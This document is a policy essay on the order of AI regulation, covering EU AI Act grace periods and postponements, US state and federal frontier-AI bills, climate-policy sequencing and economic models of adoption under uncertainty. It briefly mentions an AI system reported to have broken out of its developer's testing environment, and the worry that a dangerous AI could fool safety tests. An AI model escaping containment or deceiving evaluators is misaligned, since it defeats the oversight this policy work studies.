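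*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the evidence for this effect. It cites a 1982 study by Howard Gruenspecht of the stricter American emissions standards for new cars that took effect in 1981. Gruenspecht estimated that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. As a result, over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher than they would have been without the standards. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990 the old cars were disappearing, and carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% and hydrocarbon emissions 15% below the level expected without the standards.

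Power plants last much longer than cars, so the damage could last longer too. One study that Stavins cites found that environmental rules increased the age of American plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. But the study mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions, perhaps because new plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient. Keeping old equipment in use longer increases harm only if it is worse than its replacement would be.

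AI models differ from cars and power plants on both points. Developers replace models quickly because a better one can earn much more. Suppose an existing model is exempt, and meeting the rules for its successor would cost $2 million a month. If the successor would earn an extra $20 million a month, the developer will release it anyway. If it would earn only an extra $1 million a month, the developer earns more by selling the old model until the exemption ends. The exemption should therefore delay new models least at the leading developers and more at firms whose models are improving slowly.

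Newer models are not safer in every respect. An old chatbot may give a hospital more wrong answers than a new one would, but it may be less able to help someone make a weapon. Exempting old models could therefore increase everyday errors while slightly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

### When a changed model counts as new

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, calls this sensible because compliance takes time and effort. The exemption's value depends on how much a developer can change an old model and still qualify.

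The Commission's July 2025 guidelines favor the original developer. They date a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run and treat anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms this reading.

The guidelines apply a different rule to outside firms, which normally become responsible for a new model if they change an existing one using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If a firm can't find or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

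Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and released it in the EU in July 2025. In 2026, an outside firm retrains it with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the original amount and therefore enough to make it a new model. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the rules seem to apply to the new model without the two-year grace period, though this principle may not be straightforward to apply. If the original developer instead added 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model would still count as the old one and would keep its exemption until August 2027.

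By contrast, an old American power plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Stavins explains that this discouraged upgrades that would have made plants more efficient, and led to long disputes over what counted as maintenance or modification. The EU's approach avoids this problem because a developer can improve an old model's safeguards without bringing the new duties forward, but it also lets the developer make the model much more capable. In principle, it would be better to end the exemption when a model gains major new abilities but not when it only becomes safer, though this would depend on the unreliable capability tests discussed earlier.

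The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They also make a lasting concession to developers of older models, who don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" data if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. Developers must disclose and justify these gaps.

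The two-year exemption is long compared with the pace of the field. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's capability index is about seven weeks, so 24 months spans about 15 such periods. A developer that withdraws an exempt model before August 2027 will never have to make it comply.

Dangerous incidents are just as worrying when they involve an older model, and developers can report them without retraining the model. The EU could therefore have applied the reporting duty to existing models immediately and kept the two-year grace period for documentation and data. California's framework duty mostly avoids this problem because it applies to developers, regardless of how old their models are.

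### The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, and these rules apply mainly to firms that build AI for particular uses. They cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for both categories through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

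| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the law as aiming to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other regulation. The law began to apply on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have started.

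The argument for postponement is that the authorities weren't ready either. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only on 19 May, about 11 weeks before the duties were originally due to start. A firm that prepared on time might have spent money on compliance for a system that turned out not to be high-risk, or built its controls around requirements that later standards contradicted. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

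The argument against the delay is that job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for protection, even from firms that could have complied on time. Firms that prepared on time also paid for work that their rivals could put off. Lawmakers could have limited both problems by keeping the original date for duties that needed no new standards, such as registering systems in a public database.

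The postponement also leaves more systems exempt, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are permanently exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the version of the law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

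If firms sell 100 new hiring systems a month and each stays in use for five years without a significant change, the 16-month delay adds 1,600 exempt systems, the last of which will stay in use until late 2032. The delay also gives sellers another reason to sell before a cut-off, since a system sold in November 2027 can avoid duties that apply to one sold in January 2028.

### Why a movable deadline weakens preparation

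Suppose it costs a firm 10 to prepare for a rule now. If it waits and the deadline holds, it pays 16 because of hurried work, lost sales and perhaps a fine. If the legislature postpones the deadline, the firm can do the work later for 8. With a probability q of postponement, waiting costs on average

16 − 8q

This is less than 10 if q is above 0.75. If the legislature might also weaken the duties when it postpones them, so that complying later costs only 4, the firm gains by waiting when q is above 0.5.

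The probability of postponement also depends on what other firms do, because a legislature will hesitate to force half the hiring systems in Europe off the market. Suppose it postpones the deadline whenever fewer than half of the firms are ready. Each firm then does what it expects the others to do, so the deadline holds if firms expect each other to prepare and is postponed if they expect each other to wait.

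A postponement can be justified when it is made and still do damage later. Firms that prepared for August 2026 have seen others benefit from waiting, and may be slower to prepare for December 2027. The damage should be smaller if they believe the EU moved the date only because guidance was late, and that the guidance will be ready next time.

The EU kept its August 2025 date for general-purpose models, even though the supporting documents were late. The code of practice came out on 10 July, the guidelines on 18 July and the template for summarising training data on 24 July. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the Commission still confirmed that the timetable would not change.

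The first year without fines probably made that date easier to keep. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials would assume good faith from developers that had signed the code but did not yet follow all of it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that officials spent the year helping developers comply and discussing technical questions with them. The lack of fines also weakened the pressure to comply. But developers may prepare more for a modest penalty that officials will use than for a drastic one that seems unlikely to be imposed.

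Deadlines are also more credible if the authorities have to finish their own work first. A law could require officials to publish standards a year before firms must follow them, and postpone only the duties whose standards were late. If every duty had to wait until standards were ready, companies could gain by slowing the work down, since they often help to write technical standards. A latest possible start date limits that gain.

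Another approach is to reward firms that prepare early, so that they don't regret it if the deadline is postponed. Stavins cites the American clean air rules from 1990, which set a less demanding nitrogen oxide standard for early adopters. A frontier AI law could offer early compliers fewer inspections, although an easier safety standard would undermine the law's purpose if the risks were severe.

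The exemption for older general-purpose models ends on 2 August 2027. Developers of these models will have a weaker case for delay than the makers of high-risk systems had in 2026, because the guidelines and the code will have been available for two years.

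## Whether a first step makes the next one more likely

Legislators often defend a weak law as a beginning. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "only the first step" in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The value of such a law depends partly on whether it hastens or delays the next step.

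Take the earlier example in which welfare is 10 a year with no rule, 12 with a partial rule and 15 with a complete one. Suppose the complete rule would otherwise arrive after N years, and the partial rule delays it by d years. The partial rule gains 2 a year for N years, then loses 3 a year for d years, so it is worth having if

d < 2N/3

If the complete rule would otherwise be two years away, a first law that delays it by more than 16 months does more harm than good. If it would otherwise be nine years away, the first law can delay it by up to six years and still do more good than harm. People who think a strong AI law is close therefore have more reason to worry about passing a weak one first.

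### How a weak law could lead to a stronger one

A first law can create a regulator for later laws to use. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that AI may raise severe national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. He adds that only the federal government could handle them, and that it can't build the expertise in a few months. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the job of overseeing developers. A later Congress that wanted a strict safety standard would have staff who could enforce it.

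A weak law can also reveal facts that change people's minds. Michael Dickens, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe, makes this argument in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026). If companies have to publish safety tests and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to hear about frightening behaviour before a catastrophe.

Complying with one law also makes it cheaper to comply with similar ones. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can reuse most of it in New York, so it has less reason to fight a second law with the same duties. The saving doesn't extend to duties that no firm has performed yet, such as a compulsory audit.

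Finally, a regulated firm may want its rivals regulated too. If a developer spends $10 million a year on duties that a competitor escapes, it gains from a law that covers both. Repeal would improve its position against that competitor just as much, and would also save it the $10 million. So this motive is a reason to expect wider coverage where repeal looks unlikely, but it gives little reason to expect stricter duties.

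### How a weak law could block a stronger one

Dickens also describes "regulation fatigue", in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some. And working on a transparency bill leaves campaigners less time to push for a stronger one.

A first law can create groups with an interest in keeping it weak. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. If he is right, firms that built a business on easy audits could later lobby against stricter ones. Large developers might join them if the current rules burden new rivals more.

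Preemption is the most direct obstacle, because it stops states from passing stricter laws whatever the public thinks.

### The record in climate policy

Climate policy has a longer history of weak first steps. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner describe how California and the EU supported clean technology before they put a price on carbon. The support made the technology cheaper and built up industries that wanted more climate policy. According to Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, the political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this loop a "green spiral". Meckling and colleagues warn that such support can also pay companies too much and lock governments into poor methods.

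*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), the working-paper version of *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), lists four barriers to strict policy: cost, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other places will do nothing. A policy "ratchets up" if an early stage lowers a barrier and a stricter stage follows. It "ratchets out" if the later stage covers more sectors or places. The paper's examples include successes and failures.

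| Policy | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German renewable power target | 20% by 2020, then 30%, then at least 80% by 2050 | Tightened |
| California renewable power target | 20% by 2020, then 33%, then 50% by 2030 | Tightened |
| Free EU emissions permits for power stations | Governments later auctioned the permits | Tightened, though carbon prices stayed low |
| Lighter rules for old plants | Exemptions proved hard to remove | Stalled |
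| German support for renewable power | The industry resisted replacing it with stricter carbon pricing, on anecdotal evidence | Stalled |

Germany's first steps were expensive because solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price to bring the cost down, which attracted new manufacturers and investors, who became a political counterweight to the large utilities. But so many people installed solar panels that the surcharge on electricity rose from about €36 to €53 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013. After public complaints, the government moved towards auctions. By 2016 it had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. The policy kept growing partly because these exemptions reduced opposition to it.

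Pahle and colleagues say that to show one step caused the next, a researcher must establish that a barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit this is very difficult. In Germany, the cost of solar power was clearly a barrier, and it fell before the target rose. But world markets came to drive most of the fall, so Germany might have been able to raise its target without its own early subsidies. Pahle and colleagues also chose to study two of the most advanced places in the world on climate policy. A country that passed one weak climate law and stopped would count against the theory, but their sample doesn't include one.

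Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, tested the idea on the EU's emissions trading scheme and renewable energy directive, using documents and interviews with 19 experts. They concluded that early stages helped later ones through cost controls, payments to reluctant countries, a shift of decisions from national to EU level, and learning. But they picked two policies where they expected to find tightening, and the EU reformed both at the same time, so they could not fully separate one cause from another. Such studies are good evidence that a weak first step can lead to a stronger one, but they tell us almost nothing about how often this happens.

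Clean energy policy is also only loosely comparable to AI regulation, because it created companies that earned more when the policy got stricter. SB 53 creates no such industry, and the closest equivalent in the newer AI laws is the auditors.

### The American AI laws as a test

On paper, AI regulation in the United States has followed a promising sequence: a vetoed bill in California, a weaker law there, a similar law in New York, audits in Illinois and then a federal bill. The documents support some of the links between these steps.

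| Link | What documents show | What rests only on dates |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | The same senator wrote both and left audits out of the second | That the veto made the weaker law possible |
| SB 53 to New York's RAISE Act | The governor's approval depended on changes that brought it closer to SB 53 | That New York would have had no law without California's |
| SB 53 and RAISE to Illinois's SB 315 | All three share a template | That the earlier laws made audits easier to pass |
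| State laws to the federal bill | The June draft copied wording from SB 53, and its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork | That the federal audits came from Illinois |

SB 1047 never applied to any developer, so it could not have created a regulator or reduced anybody's compliance costs. In this case a strong proposal led to a weak law, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

California's rules spread to New York, which is a clear case of ratcheting out. The weakness of California's law, SB 53, may also have held New York's law back. Earlier drafts of New York's law included outside audits, but the final version dropped them. SB 53 has no audits either, though no document shows that this is why New York dropped them.

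Illinois went further than the earlier state laws by requiring an audit. But when it acted in July 2026, California's law, SB 53, had been in force for six months and New York's had not taken effect, so legislators had little experience to learn from. The idea of compulsory audits also predated SB 53.

The best evidence of influence comes from the federal bill. Bullock finds that parts of the June draft's transparency section repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The origin of the draft's audit provisions is less certain, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft on 4 June, about a month before Illinois enacted SB 315. The Illinois bill may have influenced Congress before it became law, but the timing of its enactment doesn't show that.

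State laws also helped cause the federal bill, in a way the legislators who wrote them may not have wanted. Obernolte had backed the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption. Without state laws, he would have had little to preempt, and Trahan would have had less to offer in exchange for federal duties. Pahle and colleagues describe the same process in climate policy, where differing state rules hinder commerce until a higher level of government steps in. The resulting single rule can be stricter or weaker than the ones it replaces.

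A list of successful laws also leaves out the failures. Utah's HB 286 used the same thresholds as California's law and passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, mainly about algorithmic discrimination, and replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices. By then xAI and the Justice Department had both sued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A first law that imposes large costs on powerful opponents can unite them against it.

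### Incidents and the 2026 elections

Events outside the legislatures explain at least as much as the earlier laws do. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, led her to support the federal bill. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July, Representative Erin Houchin gave another reason, saying that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The draft was already seven weeks old, so the escape can't explain why the bill was written, but it may have won the bill some votes.

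SB 53's incident reports probably didn't reveal these dangers, since Anthropic announced Mythos itself and California won't publish its first summary of the reports until 2027. More plausibly, the incidents gave members of Congress a reason to act, and state laws provided text they could copy.

Incidents can also prompt government action without new legislation. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a licensing system that officials made up as they went along, with no due process for the company. If he is right that more such interventions will follow, the realistic alternative to a weak federal law is improvised control by the executive. That strengthens the case for passing the weak law, even if it doesn't lead to a better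 one.

Lau and colleagues report that voters gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll asked about AI and data centers together, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about catastrophic risk.

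Sixteen days after the election, Trahan released an outline that would not preempt stricter state laws. Her party's new majority probably made Republican support for the bill less important, but pressure for this change began before the election. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a 16 June letter in which 203 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft.

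Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, also won a seat in Congress in the election. He now proposes federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists. Proposals like these suggest that the state laws have not made politicians complacent, although the year's incidents could have hidden any complacency the laws caused.

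### Is it worth campaigning for weak laws?

Dickens thinks weak laws like SB 53 are good, mostly because of what they might make possible later. He doubts that they can do much directly to prevent extinction, because an AI system able to kill everyone could probably also fool a safety test. He thinks strong laws are much better, so he would put extra effort into stronger measures.

He does not claim to know whether weak laws lead to strong ones. After a short search he found examples in both directions, and he notes that a change in public attitudes could cause both the weak laws and the strong ones. The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about Congress,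 where each law changes which companies, agencies and campaigners take part in the next debate.

The best reply to Dickens is that campaigning for a weak law may be more likely to succeed. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 and a weak one 5. If a year of campaigning raises the chance of the weak law by 30 percentage points, that year is worth 1.5. The same effort on the strong law would have to raise its chance by more than 1.5 points to be worth more. The weak law is worth more than 5 if it also makes the strong one more likely. Dickens says that a ban would need some way to monitor who can build advanced AI, and a modest law could start that monitoring.

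He can answer that there may be too little time for a long sequence of steps, and that somebody has to argue for the strong law before it can become likely. He also points out that supporters often don't have to choose between a weaker and a stronger bill. Supporting SB 53, for example, didn't draw support from a stronger bill, because none was competing with it at the time. His argument applies more to an organisation deciding where to send its staff than to a legislator deciding how to vote. He calls his arguments far from definitive.

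### The case for one federal standard

Technology companies mostly want Congress to replace state rules with a single national set. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says differing state rules are hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of some states. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he gives the example of a company that must verify its users' ages while other rules limit the personal information it may collect to do so. CCIA estimates that preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

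One argument for acting soon is that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

But there is hardly any patchwork of laws on frontier safety. Schruers's example comes from online child safety. The transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, so a developer would save little if one law replaced all three.

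Bullock makes a better argument for a federal standard, that it could be stronger than state law. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks, license auditors and ban conflicts of interest. Bullock still opposed the June draft as written because its preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, and he expects courts to apply such words to a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. The clause might therefore have blocked state child safety rules for chatbots if companies could meet them only by changing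 how they train a model.

The July text narrowed the clause to catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, then endorsed the bill, according to Lori Trahan's release *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Even the narrower clause would stop the state legislatures from taking the next step, although they have passed all the American frontier safety laws so far.

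Trahan's November outline would avoid this by making federal law a minimum. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. The industry's best reply is that a minimum would not give companies the uniform rule they want, and somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter. For frontier safety, these drawbacks seem small while the state laws remain so alike, but they would grow if the states began to demand incompatible tests.

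### Clauses that force a next step

A legislature can write the next step into the first law. The weakest way to do this is to schedule a review, such as SB 53's yearly recommendations or the update of California's climate plan every five years, because the legislature still has to pass another bill.

When a law schedules a stricter rule to take effect automatically, opponents must pass a new bill to stop it, whereas otherwise supporters must pass one to adopt it. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of getting a bill through the legislature in a given period. If the law only requires a review, the stricter rule has a 20% chance of taking effect. If the law already contains the stricter rule and a starting date, the chance is 80%. Opponents know this, so they will fight harder against the original law.

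The EU's emissions trading scheme lowers its limit on total emissions every year without a new vote. The yearly cut was 1.74% of a fixed starting amount, and in 2017 the EU was negotiating an increase to 2.2%. An AI law could likewise extend audits to smaller developers on a fixed date.

A law could also tie the extension to an event, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An event fits the risk better than a date does, but as with a threshold based on capability tests, developers gain by not reporting what would bring them new duties. Such a trigger therefore needs auditors or protected whistleblowers to work.

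A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Its effect depends on which rule expires. If safety duties expire, their opponents only have to wait. If federal preemption of state law expires, as it would have under the June draft but not the July text, states regain their powers unless Congress acts, so companies that want a single standard have a reason to make concessions to keep it.

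The three-year term in the June draft may still be too long. At the panel Keith describes, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls to one twenty-seventh in three years. An earlier expiry would let states respond sooner but give companies less time to plan under a single rule.

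No clause in a law can bind a later legislature or a higher one. The EU, for example, postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act could displace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audits are due.

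## Choosing the order when the risks are uncertain

Even if a legislature could be sure of passing a second step, it would have to decide which duties come first, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. Starting with a cheap duty that produces information can spare developers a costly rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but it also leaves people exposed to any danger while the information comes in.

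### A two-period example

A strict rule costs 10 in each of two periods and prevents all harm. A disclosure rule costs 1 and shows, before the second period begins, whether the technology is dangerous. The technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it does harm L in every period without the strict rule.

The strict rule costs 20 over the two periods, whatever the harm. Having no rule leads to expected harm of 0.2L per period, or 0.4L in total. If the legislature starts with disclosure, the disclosure costs 1 and the expected harm in the first period is 0.2L. The legislature then needs the strict rule only if the technology is dangerous, which adds an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, for a total of 3 + 0.2L.

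| Harm L | Strict from the start | Disclosure first | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 16 |
| 85 | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| 200 | 20 | 43 | 80 |

Compared with the strict rule, starting with disclosure saves 17 in expected compliance costs but adds 0.2L in expected harm, so the two orders tie when L is 85. When L is below 15, even disclosure costs more than the harm it prevents, so having no rule is cheapest.

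One AI model can pose several dangers, and the best order may differ for each. For example, a legislature could start with disclosure for bad medical advice if L is around 40 for that danger, and with a strict rule for help with biological weapons if L there is 200 or more.

### If the warning comes too late

Disclosure helps only if the developer finds the danger, officials understand the report and the legislature acts before the second period. Call the chance of all this a, and suppose that the legislature does nothing if it gets no warning. Disclosure first then costs

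1 + 2a + 0.2L × (2 − a)

| Chance of a timely warning | Cost of disclosure first at L = 40 | Disclosure first is cheapest when L is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 15 to 85 |
| 50% | 14 | 20 to 60 |
| 25% | 15.5 | 30 to 53 |
| 0% | 17 | Never |

When the warning is less reliable, starting with disclosure is worse than having no rule if the potential harm is small, and worse than the strict rule if the harm is large. The 50% row also applies if the warning always arrives in time but half of dangerous technologies can no longer be contained by then, for instance because people have downloaded a model's weights.

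Disclosure first looks better if the harm starts small. If a dangerous technology would cause harm of 10 in the first period and 200 in the second, the loss from disclosure first is only 5 with a reliable warning, while the loss from the strict rule is still 20. This is a reason to collect information while models are weak.

A fourth option, which can cost less than the other three, is to start with the strict rule, require testing at the same time, and repeal the rule if the technology proves safe. With reliable tests this costs 10 + 1 + 2 = 13, whatever the harm. That is always less than keeping the strict rule for both periods, and less than starting with disclosure when L is above 50. But this option works only if tests can find the danger while the strict rule is holding the technology back. Two economic models of AI adoption reach different answers largely because they make different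 assumptions about whether tests can do this.

### Holding back while the risk becomes clearer

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, which would harm every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

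A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss is what a sector stuck with the new technology would lose from then on, including the damage.

In the main example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and η is one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. The formula implies that after 30 years, 29% of sectors should be using the new technology if its growth rate is 2.6%, and 14% if it is 3.8%.

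Faster growth delays adoption partly because damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Also, when growth is nearly as high as the model's 4% discount rate, most of the benefits come far in the future, so waiting a few years loses little of their total value. Faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where damage would be smaller than output, because the new technology is eventually worth using there even after a disaster.

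The 40-year figure is not a forecast for AI, because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so waiting early on forgoes almost no benefit, whereas AI already has valuable uses. The figure also depends on how long a disaster would take to become apparent. If that took two years on average instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in under 12 years.

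Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because each counts only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A single tax on all uses of the technology would slow adoption but could not change the order. A separate tax for each sector could change it, but regulators would need to know a lot about every sector to set these taxes.

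A simpler policy lets sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and makes the rest wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox" and prove that, if firms ignore part of the damage, some version of it is better than no regulation. They see this as support for the EU AI Act's approach, which puts heavier duties on high-risk uses. But a sandbox, like other rules on uses, would do little about a stolen or escaped model.

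### When only use reveals the harm

The case for delay weakens if regulators can discover harms only by watching people use AI, because slow adoption then also slows learning. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse that adoption.

In the paper's January 2024 manuscript, Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm before the second period equals the share of possible adoption that happens in the first, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance. The damage from harmful AI exceeds its benefits, so society would withdraw it after discovering the harm, if it could.

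Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the harm however many people use the technology. Some of the limits in the manuscript contain errors, such as a minus sign where the payoffs imply a plus, so these figures are calculated directly from the payoffs.

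| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, the expected damage of 1.08 slightly exceeds the benefit, so society would not adopt AI if it could learn nothing from using it. If society can learn from use and reverse its decision, an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period is worth accepting, because AI has a 73% chance of proving safe and bringing benefits in the second. If it can't reverse adoption, a smaller trial is better. At a 20% chance of harm, waiting is best because the laboratory may catch a harmful technology before anyone depends on it.

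Laboratory learning works best when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside. Gans mentions drugs and building codes as areas where testing before sale is common. Laboratory learning works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but may later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial could miss both effects. A regulator might therefore let schools use AI and watch the results, while requiring developers to test before release whether their models can help with biological weapons.

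Using a technology to learn whether it is harmful is a poor approach when the harm could be catastrophic. If the damage in the example were 1,000 instead of 4, trying the technology would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 0.2%, even if adoption could be reversed.

A small trial can sometimes provide the information with much less exposure. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a controlled trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to permit or forbid release. They argue that taxing harm isn't enough, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what a developer believes.

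### Reversible steps or a single package

After communism, governments in Eastern Europe faced a similar choice between reforming their economies all at once or step by step. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled this choice, assuming that nobody knows in advance how well the reforms will work or how they will affect each person. They found that gradual reforms may be easier to start, and that early steps should create supporters for later ones, the political effect discussed earlier. Gradual reform may also encourage investment, because firms gain less by waiting.

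A simple comparison shows when reversible steps are better than a single package. Going step by step saves R if the reform fails, because there is less to undo. It loses D if the reform works, because the full benefits come later. If p is the chance of success, steps are better when

(1 − p) × R > p × D

With R at 15 and D at 10, regulating in steps is better if the chance of success is below 60% and the first step shows whether the rest will work. Requiring audits for a year may show whether there are enough competent auditors, but it can't show whether a licensing office would make good decisions.

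*Gradualism versus Big Bang*, a study of countries leaving communism, simulates how gradual and rapid reform affect growth when governments may have to reverse a reform. It finds that even a fairly small chance of reversal favours gradual reform, and that politicians' short time horizons favour it further. The simulations rely on earlier estimates for those countries, so the result supports the general logic of gradual reform more than any particular timetable for regulating AI.

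The comparison with AI is also imperfect because in Eastern Europe the main uncertainty was how the reform would turn out, whereas with AI the effects of the technology are uncertain too. A legislature can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, though it can repeal a licence requirement the next year. If the main worry is releases that can't be undone, starting with a strict rule and relaxing it later is easier to reverse than the opposite order.

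That advantage disappears if the strict rule is hard to repeal. In the working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland find that gradual reforms can become harder to reverse once people have invested in response to them. Strict AI rules could also become harder to repeal if companies built businesses around them. An early review date would help only if legislators were willing to repeal a rule that proved unnecessary.

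### What to require first

Proposals for frontier AI put duties in different orders, and each depends on assumptions about how fast AI advances and what regulators can do.

| Order | Assumed speed of progress | What regulators must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
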